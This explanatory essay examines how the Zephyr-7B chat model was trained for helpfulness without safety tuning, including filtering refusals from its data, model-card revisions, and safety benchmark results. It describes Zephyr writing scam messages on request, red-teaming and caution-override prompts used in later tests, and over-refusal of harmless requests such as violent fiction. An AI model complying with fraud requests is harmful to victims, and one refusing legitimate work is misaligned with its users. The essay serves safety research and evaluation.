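# Zephyr's missing safety tuning and how Lewis Tunstall and his co-authors presented it

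## What is Zephyr, and what was it trained to do?

Zephyr-7B is a chat model, a program that reads a typed message and writes a reply. The "7B" refers to its roughly seven billion trained parameters. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download those parameters, run them and retrain them. Lewis Tunstall and thirteen co-authors released it in October 2023. Most of them worked at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Tunstall was a machine learning engineer in its research team, with a doctorate in theoretical physics according to O'Reilly's *Lewis Tunstall*. He and his co-authors signed their paper as the H4 team. H4 stands for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy".

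The team made two versions of Zephyr in quick succession. The paper *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) covers the second, Zephyr-7B-β. So does Hugging Face's model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*, a page published with the model that describes its training, uses and limits.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and intent alignment

Helpfulness is how well a response meets the user's request. Harmlessness means avoiding responses that injure, deceive or enable crime, even when a user asks for them. Most requests can be answered in a way that is both helpful and harmless. The two goals conflict when somebody asks for, say, a text message that will trick a stranger into revealing their bank details, because the response that best meets the request would be harmful and a refusal wouldn't help the person asking.

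Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made this conflict measurable. At the AI company Anthropic, they hired people to chat with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with ordinary writing, questions and plans, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, a practice known as red-teaming. They picked the more harmful response so that they could push each conversation as far as it would go. Bai and colleagues conceded that the harmlessness data was probably not ideal for teaching a model to behave well. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

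Bai and colleagues used these choices to train preference models, which predict the response a person would favour. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model trained for helpfulness that simply ignored harm would score about 50% on the red-teaming pairs, but this one tended to rate the wrong response higher. Mixing the two datasets largely solved the problem. Chat models trained on both were still very helpful and much less harmful, while those trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to red-team.

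Anthropic kept the distinction in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which compares "helpful" models with "HH" models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers started with a purely helpful model and aimed to make a harmless one from it.

Zephyr descends from another line of work, which did not include harmlessness training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, also from 2022, used human comparisons to make language models follow instructions, and Bai and colleagues named its lack of harmlessness training as the main difference from their own work. Tunstall and colleagues say that their approach follows similar stages to InstructGPT's. Their stated aim is a model "aligned to user intent", meaning one that does what its user asks. They complained that earlier small models "do not respond well to natural prompts".

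The Zephyr paper aims for helpfulness, which it calls intent alignment, and explicitly leaves safety out. Its meaning of "aligned" is therefore narrower than a newcomer might assume, since a model that writes an excellent scam message on request would count as aligned.

### From base model to preference data

The H4 team built Zephyr from Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question. Mistral has disclosed nothing about Mistral 7B's training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Zephyr* entry. All the training data the H4 team added came from other language models, with no human annotation. The team ran its experiments on 16 A100 chips, and a run typically took two to four hours.

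The first stage of Zephyr's training was distilled supervised fine-tuning (dSFT), in which a model learns to imitate dialogues written by a stronger one. The dialogues came from UltraChat, which Ding, Chen and colleagues built without human queries and described in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote both sides of 1.47 million conversations. The H4 team filtered these down to about 200,000 and trained Mistral 7B to assign high probability to the responses in them. This stage did not train the model to distinguish better responses from worse ones.

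The next stage used a dataset named UltraFeedback to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 and included StarChat, an earlier model by Tunstall and others. Each model wrote a response, and GPT-4 scored all four side by side.

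Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 mark responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not for harmlessness. Each criterion had a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description of what every mark meant. For instruction-following, a 1 meant that the response was irrelevant to the request and a 5 that it met every requirement. Read literally, that scale puts a flat refusal near the bottom. Cui and colleagues also say they did not deliberately add safety-oriented conversations, and they warn that models trained on the data could still behave toxically or unethically "if prompted adversarially".

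The H4 team turned the scores into training data by reducing each set of four responses to a pair. The response with the highest score became the "chosen" one, and a random pick from the other three became the "rejected" one. The team picked at random because it wanted variety and because always taking the worst response would have made the pairs too easy. Other researchers adopted the procedure. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses it and points out that a model trained this way learns from more capable models, not directly from human feedback.

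According to the paper, the mean of GPT-4's marks decided the winner. But Argilla, a data-annotation company that examined the dataset, found that Zephyr's pairs relied on a separate overall grade out of 10, which GPT-4 had attached to a written critique of each response. Some of those grades were plainly wrong, with hundreds of responses receiving both a scathing critique and a perfect 10. When Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the mean marks, the chosen response changed in about half the cases.

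The mix-up makes little difference for harmlessness, because nobody asked GPT-4 about harm by either route. The instructions for the critique, which Cui and colleagues print in full, told it to consider helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how far the answer followed instructions.

### The dDPO objective

The last stage was distilled direct preference optimization, or dDPO, which trains the model to favour the responses that the stronger model scored higher. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

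$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{dSFT}}(y|x)
$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{dSFT}}$ is a frozen copy from the previous stage. The log-ratio $r(y)$ compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same response: it is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$, which Tunstall and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. (Their Equation 1 maximises the logarithm; putting a minus sign in front gives the loss.)

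Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios for a pair of responses are 0. The margin, which is $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios, is also 0, so its sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-ratio to +2 for the chosen response, making it about seven times as probable as before, and lowers it to −3 for the rejected one, making it about a twentieth as probable. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, its sigmoid is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. Training repeats this over all the pairs, and each pair has less effect on the model as its margin grows.

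The real run went much further than this example. On the evaluation pairs, Hugging Face reports an average margin of 3.80, the difference between −4.52 for chosen responses and −8.32 for rejected ones. These figures are log-ratios multiplied by 0.1, so the log-ratios themselves are about −45 and −83, and the finished model gave even the chosen responses a lower probability than the dSFT model had. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two. The model ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, yet its average loss on them was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Tunstall and colleagues saw the overfitting but kept training because three passes over the data gave the best benchmark scores.

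The formula contains a prompt, two responses and a record of which one won, but no term measures the harm either response would do. If both responses comply with a request for a scam message, training favours the more polished scam. If one complies and the other refuses, training reinforces whichever GPT-4 scored higher. GPT-4 may well have marked down some harmful responses anyway. But Zephyr would have learned harmlessness from this only by accident, because GPT-4 had other instructions and nobody had chosen the prompts for that purpose.

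A later check on the labels fits this picture. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three independent automatic scorers. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the chosen-over-rejected order 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance (p = 0.033). I would not put much weight on the gap between 45% and 50%, since many of the prompts presumably have nothing to do with harm and give a safety scorer little to judge. More cautiously, the labels seem to hold almost no information about safety, with perhaps a slight tilt against it.

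### How the model scored

Tunstall and colleagues tested Zephyr mainly on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas. The model answers an opening question and then a fixed follow-up. GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average rating. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions. GPT-4 compares each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

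| Model | Size | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | 6.84 | not reported |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 7B | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.28 |

In October 2023, Zephyr beat Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench and came within about two points of it on AlpacaEval. This was striking because Meta's model was ten times Zephyr's size and had been trained on a large and costly body of human feedback. No other open 7B chat model at the time scored as high as Zephyr on either test. Zephyr was still much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

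The team also measured what each stage contributed, using shorter training runs. With dSFT alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and 85.65% on AlpacaEval. Adding one pass of dDPO raised this to 7.00 and 86.07%. With dDPO alone, the model scored only 4.76 and 30.76%, partly because it never properly learned the format of a conversation. Most of Zephyr's ability to chat thus came from imitating GPT-3.5, and the preference stage gave it an edge over its rivals.

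These scores need some care, because GPT-4 judged both the training pairs and the tests. Tunstall and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, as well as long responses that may be wrong. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe on the rebuilt pairs. Although half of the chosen responses had changed, Argilla reports almost the same results, 7.30 and 91.42%. The benchmarks were apparently not very sensitive to which response the judge had preferred, which is another reason for caution.

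MT-Bench and AlpacaEval were even less sensitive to harm. MT-Bench covers eight areas: reasoning, roleplay, mathematics, coding, writing, humanities, science and extracting information from text. The Zephyr paper describes AlpacaEval's questions as "mostly focused on helpfulness". Both tests mainly reward giving users what they ask for, so a model that complied with every harmful request could still have done very well on them.

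## What did the authors say and do about safety?

Tunstall and colleagues addressed safety in the last paragraph of their introduction, which they opened by noting "an important caveat". They wrote that they were concerned with intent alignment for helpfulness and had not considered whether their models "produce harmful outputs or provide illegal advice". They cited Bai and colleagues here, so they knew the distinction between helpfulness and harmlessness and chose to work only on helpfulness.

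Neither the abstract nor the closing section on conclusions and limitations has such a warning. The two weaknesses listed in the closing section are GPT-4's bias as a judge and the open question of whether the method works on models as large as Llama2-70B. A reader of only the abstract and the conclusion would learn that Zephyr was "aligned to user intent" and could easily miss that this did not include safety. But the authors didn't hide the omission. They put a caveat in the introduction, which is a prominent place for one, and a warning in the opening paragraph of the model card, where people who download the model are more likely to see it.

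The authors said they left safety out because it is harder to address with distillation, which can only use the output of publicly available models and so brings "added challenges in curating that type of synthetic data". They called safety "an important subject for future work".

Tunstall and his co-authors explain this only briefly and do not say what the challenges were. To use distillation to teach a model to decline harmful requests, a team needs harmful requests, a teacher model that declines them well, and a way to discard the cases in which the teacher complied or refused for no good reason. Any of these could have been the obstacle. The two datasets the team used were not built for this, so it would have had to find or make more data. Tunstall and his co-authors do not describe a failed attempt, so their statement explains why they did not try and is not a finding that safety training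 was impractical.

In the acknowledgements, Tunstall and his co-authors thank Yacine Jernite, a colleague at Hugging Face, for advice on "preparing responsible model releases", but they don't say what he advised or what they changed as a result.

### The scam text in the appendix

In an appendix, Tunstall and colleagues test two prompts that they describe as having harmful intent. One asks the model to "roast" the user, which means to insult them for fun, and the other asks for a scam text message. They compare responses from the dSFT model, which was trained only to imitate dialogues, with responses from the finished model, which had also gone through dDPO.

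The dSFT model roasted the user, mocking their taste in music, their sense of humour and the burnt chicken they had brought to a potluck. The finished model instead offered "constructive criticism", with tips on communication and time management. This is a more polite response but a worse one, because a person who asks for a roast wants jokes, and the jokes harm nobody.

Both models wrote the scam message. The dSFT model's message told the victim that they had won $50,000 and should reply with their bank account information. The finished model's message offered a new iPhone in return for personal and bank details and urged the victim to hurry. After the closing quotation mark, the model added a disclaimer that the text was fake and "intended for educational purposes only", which a scammer would leave out when copying the message.

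So the preference stage softened the model's response to a fairly harmless request but did not stop it from complying with a harmful one. This is consistent with the stage's training data, in which GPT-4 had scored responses without instructions to consider harm. But the evidence is only one printed response per model to each of two prompts, and the team used random sampling, so another run could have produced something different. The example shows that Zephyr would write a scam message when asked, but it doesn't show how often the model would comply with harmful requests in general.

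The authors wrote in the caption that including red-teaming examples in the dDPO stage would probably make the model safer. A training pair could consist of the request for a scam text, a refusal marked as "chosen" and the scam itself marked as "rejected". The loss function would not need to change, since it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one regardless of what they contain.

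The caption fits a little awkwardly with the introduction, where the authors present safety as technically harder because the data is difficult to curate. In the caption, they name the kind of data that would help and the stage where it would go. Both can be true, because a team can know which data it needs and still find it laborious to produce. But by the authors' own account, they were missing a set of examples and did not need a new training method.

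### What the team removed from UltraChat

The team did not add safety training, and according to Hugging Face's model card, it also removed "the in-built alignment of these datasets". Hugging Face reports that Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench and became more helpful after this removal, but warns that the model is, as a result, "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so".

"Alignment" on the card means nearly the opposite of what it means in the paper. The paper uses the word for what the team adds to make a model respond well to its users, while the card uses it for something already in the data that made the model less helpful and that the team removed.

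Omitting safety training affects a model differently from removing caution. Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 1,000 dialogues in which the user asks for something dangerous, and the assistant declines in 900 of them. A team that only omits safety training keeps these dialogues, and the model picks up a tendency to decline by imitating them. If the team instead filters out every dialogue that contains a refusal, only the 100 in which the assistant complies remain. The model would then learn to comply from the filtered data, even though nobody had written any new harmful examples.

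Whether anything like this happened with Zephyr depends on what the filters removed. Tunstall and colleagues first ran dSFT on all of UltraChat, and disliked that the resulting model capitalized words incorrectly and often began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in about 5% of the dataset. They also applied "several filters to focus on helpfulness and remove the undesired model responses", which left only about one dialogue in seven.

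The authors do not list the filters or say how many dialogues each one removed. The only example they quote is a habitual phrase that the student model had learned from GPT-3.5. Removing it from an answer about car cleaning has nothing to do with safety, and most people would call it an improvement.

The filter may well have removed refusals too, because chatbots of the time often began them with the kind of phrases it searched for, explaining what they were as an AI and what they did not have or could not do. The warning on the model card also suggests this. If the team had removed only clumsy openings, it would have had little reason to conclude that the model was now likely to produce problematic text. On the other hand, GPT-3.5 had written the users' questions as well as the replies, and presumably few of those questions were harmful requests, such as requests for scam messages, so there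 may have been few refusals of that kind to remove.

Most likely, the team set out to remove an irritating habit and also removed some real caution, but the paper doesn't show how much. Hugging Face hosts both the original and the filtered dataset, so anyone could count the refusals in each.

The card's plural "these datasets" is also puzzling, because the only processing step the paper describes for UltraFeedback is turning sets of four scored responses into pairs. The authors don't mention removing refusals or disclaimers from that dataset.

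The claim about performance is also hard to check. To test it, the team would have needed to run an ablation, comparing the scores of two models that differed only in whether their training data had gone through the filters. Tunstall and colleagues report ablations of the training stages and of the number of passes over the data, but none of the filtering. They describe the faults of the model trained on all of UltraChat but don't give its MT-Bench score. Even that score would not have isolated the effect of the filters, since the filtered dataset was also much smaller and had better capitalization.

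Comparing the two Zephyr models doesn't show the effect of the removal either. The first, Zephyr-7B-α, scored 6.88 on MT-Bench, and Zephyr-7B-β scored 7.34. The team had already made the same claim, in the same words, about the alpha model in Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Alpha*, so the removal can't explain the difference. The models also differed in other ways, including dDPO training, which took one pass over the data for alpha and three for beta.

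The claim is still plausible, because a judge that rates answers for helpfulness would probably mark down a model that keeps saying it has no personal experience. But the team gives no figure for the size of the gain and doesn't indicate whether it came from dropping the pointless disclaimers or from dropping refusals. If it came entirely from dropping the disclaimers, the team could have kept the refusals without lowering the model's scores.

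Zephyr is therefore a helpfulness-only model in a fairly strong sense, although the team didn't use that label in the paper or the model card. They trained it for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, and by their own account removed some of the caution it would otherwise have inherited from ChatGPT.

### How the model cards changed

The team revised its model cards several times after release. Two of the changes related to safety: one deleted advice about who should use the model, and the other reworded the description of its missing safety tuning.

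| Card | Licence | Advises educational and research use only | What the card says is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, 10 October 2023 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | yes | alignment "with techniques like RLHF" |
| Alpha, after the licence change | MIT | yes | the same |
| Alpha, by November 2024 | MIT | no | the same |
| Beta, late October 2023 | MIT | yes | the same |
| Beta, by November 2024 | MIT | no | alignment "for safety within the RLHF phase" |

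The alpha card of 10 October 2023 warned of problematic text and added that the model "should only be used for educational and research purposes". The model's licence also prohibited commercial use, but that restriction was not part of a safety policy. A user who asked for more permissive terms in a Hugging Face discussion was told that the team had chosen a non-commercial licence to comply with UltraChat's licence. UltraChat's owners then switched to the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Tunstall changed Zephyr's licence to MIT on 13 October, according to Hugging Face's *Commit History* (2023) for the alpha model.

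The team still advised people to use the model only for education and research after the licence changed. Both the advice and the MIT licence appear in a copy of the model card on Hugging Face's *zephyr 7B alpha GGUF* page, where another user had published a compressed version of the model. For a time, then, the team advised against uses that its licence allowed, and a company could have ignored the advice without breaking the licence's terms.

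The beta card began with the same advice. On 27 October 2023 Leandro von Werra, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed an edit to the card under his username, lvwerra (2023), in *Update README.md*, and Tunstall accepted it the same day. The edit added a link to the paper directly after the advice but didn't change the advice itself.

By November 2024 the team had removed from both cards the advice to use the model only for education and research. The warning that the model would probably generate problematic text remained.

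Tunstall presumably deleted the sentence from the alpha model's card, since every edit in its history carries his username. He edited the card on 21 November 2023 and again later, but the history does not show which edit removed the advice. It is unclear who deleted the sentence from beta's card. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for that model gives no dates and lists edits by several people, including Tunstall and his co-author Clémentine Fourrier, and none of the edit titles mentions the deletion. Nobody recorded a reason in either history. The team may have wanted to encourage commercial use, or may have thought the sentence pointless under an MIT licence, but the edit titles don't support one explanation over the other.

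Both cards originally stated that Zephyr had not been "aligned to human preferences with techniques like RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chat model on people's judgements of its responses. Nathan Lambert, another co-author, proposed the other revision, a change to the beta card, in *Update README.md* under the username natolambert. His comment was "Make readme truthful about RLHF training :)", and Tunstall accepted the change. The revised card stated that the model had not been aligned to human preferences "for safety within the RLHF phase", as the comparison of the two versions on Hugging Face shows.

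Lambert had a point, because the original sentence could suggest that Zephyr had received no preference training at all, when dDPO was the main subject of the paper. His version was also more precise about what was missing, namely safety. But it introduced a smaller inaccuracy, because Zephyr never had an RLHF phase in the strict sense. GPT-4 rather than humans supplied the preferences, and direct preference optimization doesn't use reinforcement learning. "RLHF" here seems to be shorthand for any training on preferences.

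The page for this edit shows no date. The Hugging Face user mlabonne posted a copy of the beta card that has von Werra's link to the paper but still includes the advice on research use and the old sentence about RLHF, so both safety-related changes to the beta card must have come after 27 October 2023. Lambert's correction was never made to the alpha card, which kept the original sentence even after the advice on research use was removed.

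In both versions of the sentence, the team also says that Zephyr, unlike ChatGPT, did not have "in-the-loop filtering of responses", meaning a separate check on what the model writes before the user sees it. This is partly unavoidable for an open-weight model, since people who run it on their own computers can leave out any filter its makers supply. However, the team also ran its own public demo and invited readers of the card to try it.

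### What Tunstall said himself

The paper's caveat comes from all fourteen authors, and the cards come from a team. Tunstall's individual part was mostly making edits, such as changing the alpha model's licence and accepting the revisions by von Werra and Lambert.

Tunstall came closest to giving a personal view in a talk on how ChatGPT works and how others might reproduce it. According to an undated report by Panter, which hosted the talk, he praised ChatGPT's capabilities and alignment but listed several limitations. One was that the alignment sometimes "interferes with valid use cases". For example, ChatGPT declined to write a gory medieval story about a family dinner because of the violence. He also raised data privacy, unpredictable changes in performance after updates, and the cost of collecting human preference data.

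This is a complaint about exaggerated safety, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The complaint is reasonable, since violent fiction is legal and common, and the story would have hurt nobody. But it does not imply that a model should also write scam messages, and Panter does not attribute that view to Tunstall. Panter also does not connect the gory story to the decision to filter UltraChat, although Zephyr appears in one of the charts from the talk.

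The example suggests one reason safety data might have been hard to distil. A student model that learned refusals from ChatGPT would have learned the bad ones along with the good unless somebody had separated them. That would fit the paper's remark about the challenges of curating such data, but Tunstall and his co-authors did not make the connection in print.

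## How unsafe was Zephyr, and what would safety training have cost?

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) measured how often Zephyr gave unsafe responses to harmful requests, which the two examples in the Zephyr paper could not show. Vidgen and colleagues tested both Zephyr models in early November 2023, shortly after the H4 team released the second.

### Results on SimpleSafetyTests

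SimpleSafetyTests has 100 short English prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, with 20 in each of five areas of harm. Half are questions, such as whether to start a Ponzi scheme, and half are commands, such as to write a working phishing email. The researchers chose requests that a chat model should refuse in almost any application.

They gave the prompts to 15 models, 11 of them open. Three trained annotators judged whether each response was unsafe, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 92% of the responses. The table gives the unsafe-response rate (the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe response) for six of the open models.

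| Model | Child abuse | Illegal items | Physical harm | Scams and fraud | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | All prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0–4) |
| Zephyr-7B-α | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 (5–16) |
| Vicuna 13B | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 24 (17–33) |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 30 | 30 | 35 | 55 | 30 | 36 (27–46) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 55 | 49 (39–59) |
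| Wizard-Mega 13B | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 50 (40–60) |

Vidgen and colleagues report only the rates. The intervals given here are standard 95% intervals for a proportion out of 100, and they show roughly how much a rate might have changed with a different set of similar prompts. They are wide, and the figures for a single area are even less precise, because one response there changes the rate by five percentage points.

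Zephyr-7B-β gave an unsafe response to about a third of these blatant requests, and to 11 of the 20 about scams and fraud. This was poor but not unusual for an open model at the time. Mistral 7B Instruct, Mistral's own chat model built from the same base, did somewhat worse, although the two intervals overlap.

Llama2-Chat 13B, which Meta had safety-tuned over several rounds, gave no unsafe responses. Zephyr had beaten the 70B version of Llama2-Chat on MT-Bench, so the ranking on that benchmark is weak evidence of safety. But SimpleSafetyTests contains no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score of 0%. Vidgen and colleagues note that Meta recommended running Llama2 without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to reduce its refusals of harmless requests.

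The researchers also ran every model with a system prompt that Mistral had published, which tells the model to answer with care, respect and truth and to avoid harmful content. This cut Zephyr-7B-β's rate of unsafe responses from 36% to 17%. A developer can add such a prompt in a minute without retraining the model, but anyone running an open-weight model can also delete it. The researchers did not measure whether the prompt made the models refuse more harmless requests.

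### Why the two Zephyr models differed

Zephyr-7B-β was unsafe four times as often as Zephyr-7B-α. Their intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation.

The most likely cause is perhaps beta's longer preference training, which ran for three passes of dDPO compared with one for alpha. By the end of training, the average log-ratio for chosen responses was about −45 for beta and only about −10 for alpha, so beta had moved much further from its starting point. The extra passes could have reduced the caution that remained after the dSFT stage.

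However, the models differed in other ways too. Hugging Face describes alpha's dialogues only as "a variant of" UltraChat, which may not be the selection that the team used for beta. In the training logs on the two model cards, the reward changes by 0.05 per unit of change in log-probability for alpha and by 0.1 for beta, so the team evidently set the constant $\beta$ half as high for the alpha model. After subtracting the effect of dDPO, the same logs give the chosen evaluation responses an average log-probability of about −287 under alpha's dSFT model and −254 under beta's. Either the two runs started from different dSFT models or the team evaluated them on different pairs.

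The prompt format may also have affected the results. Vidgen and colleagues put a plain-text label for the user before every prompt, a format the H4 team had not used in training, and the two models may have responded to it differently.

No experiment isolates the cause. Researchers could do this by training a single dSFT model for one, two and three passes of dDPO and running the 100 prompts after each. This would not be expensive, since the H4 team published its data and code and its runs took only a few hours.

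Alpha's low rate also complicates the model cards' explanation, which is that either model may produce problematic text because the datasets' built-in alignment was removed. Whatever the team removed from alpha's data, removing it was not enough on its own to make a model as compliant as beta.

### Inherited refusals

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests even if nobody deliberately trains it to. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5, which generated the UltraChat dialogues, to decline such requests, so Zephyr could learn to refuse them from any refusals left in the filtered dialogues.

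Zephyr may also have learned some safe behavior from its preference data. Tunstall and colleagues give Claude, Falcon and Llama as examples of the models that supply responses in this kind of dataset. Some of these models were cautious, and GPT-4, itself safety-tuned, may sometimes have scored their refusals highest.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in Vicuna, a Llama model trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Vicuna had no deliberate safety tuning, but it declined to explain how to kill someone.

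Wizard-Mega, like Vicuna, is a 13B Llama model trained partly on shared ChatGPT conversations, but its developer first deleted responses in which the assistant refused or called itself an AI language model. Its unsafe-response rate was 50%, against 24% for Vicuna. This gap would be expected if filtering out refusals removes caution inherited from ChatGPT, and it makes a similar effect in Zephyr more believable. It isn't proof, because Wizard-Mega was also trained on two other datasets.

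The other 64 responses from Zephyr-7B-β included refusals, but the annotators also passed responses that were garbled, irrelevant or too poor to help anyone, so the test doesn't measure how often the model refused.

Some users found Zephyr too cautious. In a Hugging Face discussion, one person asked for an "uncensored" version because Zephyr had failed their usual test of asking which ethnicity of women is the most attractive. Others disagreed, and one said that the alpha model had seemed "fairly uncensored" in extensive testing. A few comments can't establish how often Zephyr refused requests, but they illustrate how a model can refuse a question about taste while a closely related model writes scam messages. Inherited caution is inconsistent in this way because nobody decided what the model should refuse.

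### Was safety data hard to make?

Tunstall and his co-authors said that safety data was difficult to curate, but in September 2023, a month before Zephyr's release, Bianchi and colleagues had described a fairly simple way to make it.

The researchers took 2,000 random questions from a public collection of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe response, usually a refusal. The researchers then reviewed the responses by hand. This is distillation from a publicly available model, the same one that had generated UltraChat.

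Bianchi and colleagues mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on each mixture. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores started to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The pattern was similar for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

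The safer models were about as capable as before. The first three columns below show accuracy on standard tests of reading, science knowledge and physical common sense. The last shows the percentage of comparisons each model won on the first 300 AlpacaEval questions, as judged by ChatGPT.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
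| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The drawback was exaggerated safety. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with misplaced caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few examples of questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer.

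Bianchi and colleagues' work partly supports the H4 team's explanation. They found no existing instruction dataset designed for safety, and they judged the public red-teaming data unsuitable as it stood because its responses were often too generic. Phrasing also mattered, since models trained on safety examples written as questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on examples written as commands. Making good safety data therefore took some thought, but a small team did it with a public dataset, GPT-3.5 and a manual review, so it looks more like a few weeks' work than a technical barrier.

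It is less certain how the results would have applied to Zephyr. LLaMA 7B won only about 30% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, while Zephyr won 90%, and safety training might reduce a stronger chat model's performance more. It is also unclear whether the number of safety examples matters or their share of the training data. If the share matters, 3% of Zephyr's 200,000 dialogues would be 6,000 examples, several times what Bianchi and colleagues needed.

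Mazeika, Phan and colleagues came closer to testing Zephyr's own recipe in *HarmBench* (2024). They started from the same Mistral base model, used Zephyr's code and trained on UltraChat dialogues, but they also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. An automated red-teaming program kept revising those requests to get past the model's refusals. The resulting model was more resistant than Zephyr to every kind of attack they tried.

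This model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, against 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that their method can preserve general performance. That is generous, since half a point is about as much as Zephyr gained between its alpha and beta versions. The comparison is also imperfect because Mistral trained its chat model on different data. Zephyr-7B-β, which scored 7.34, would be no better as a baseline, because it had additional preference training on UltraFeedback. The fairest comparison in the Zephyr paper is probably the model trained with dSFT alone, which scored 6.64, but that differs in other ways too.

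Mazeika and colleagues used a moderate amount of computing. They trained for 16 hours on eight A100 chips, or 128 chip-hours, while a typical Zephyr run took 32 to 64. Most of that computing went toward making the model resist determined attackers. Teaching a model to decline a plain request for a scam message is much easier, and the results from Bianchi and colleagues suggest that it can take far less computing.

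### Hugging Face's constitutional AI recipe

Some members of the H4 team took up safety after releasing Zephyr. Hugging Face published *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* on 1 February 2024, about three months after the Zephyr paper. Its seven authors, with Shengyi Huang listed first and Tunstall second, had all co-written the Zephyr paper.

The team adapted a method from Anthropic in which a model corrects itself using a written list of principles called a constitution. Mistral 7B Instruct first responded to a red-teaming prompt, often by complying. It then criticized its response in light of a principle and rewrote it. The team used the rewritten responses for supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, it paired each rewritten response, marked "chosen", with the original, marked "rejected". The caption in the Zephyr paper had suggested adding this kind of red-teaming data to dDPO.

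Unlike distillation, the method also doesn't need a teacher model that already refuses well. The team chose Mistral 7B Instruct because it was helpful and had few guardrails. The prompts came from about 42,600 examples in Anthropic's public harmlessness data. The team still had to do some curation because the small model sometimes failed to detect that its response broke a principle, and they had to supply worked examples to keep the rewrites clean.

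The team measured helpfulness with MT-Bench. Adding 15% of the new dataset to the supervised stage raised the score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team thought this was probably because the data came from a strong chat model, so the gain isn't evidence that safety tuning itself makes a model more helpful. Scores after preference training varied more, but the team found no evidence of a significant loss.

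The safety test was much smaller, with the team counting how often each model avoided undesirable content on ten red-teaming prompts. The model with both stages of constitutional training succeeded on all ten, and the baseline on five. When the team added a prompt designed to override the model's caution, the counts fell to five and one. The results are convincing evidence that the training helped, but with ten prompts even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%. Hugging Face titled this part of the post "Vibes based evaluation". The team did not report a test for exaggerated safety.

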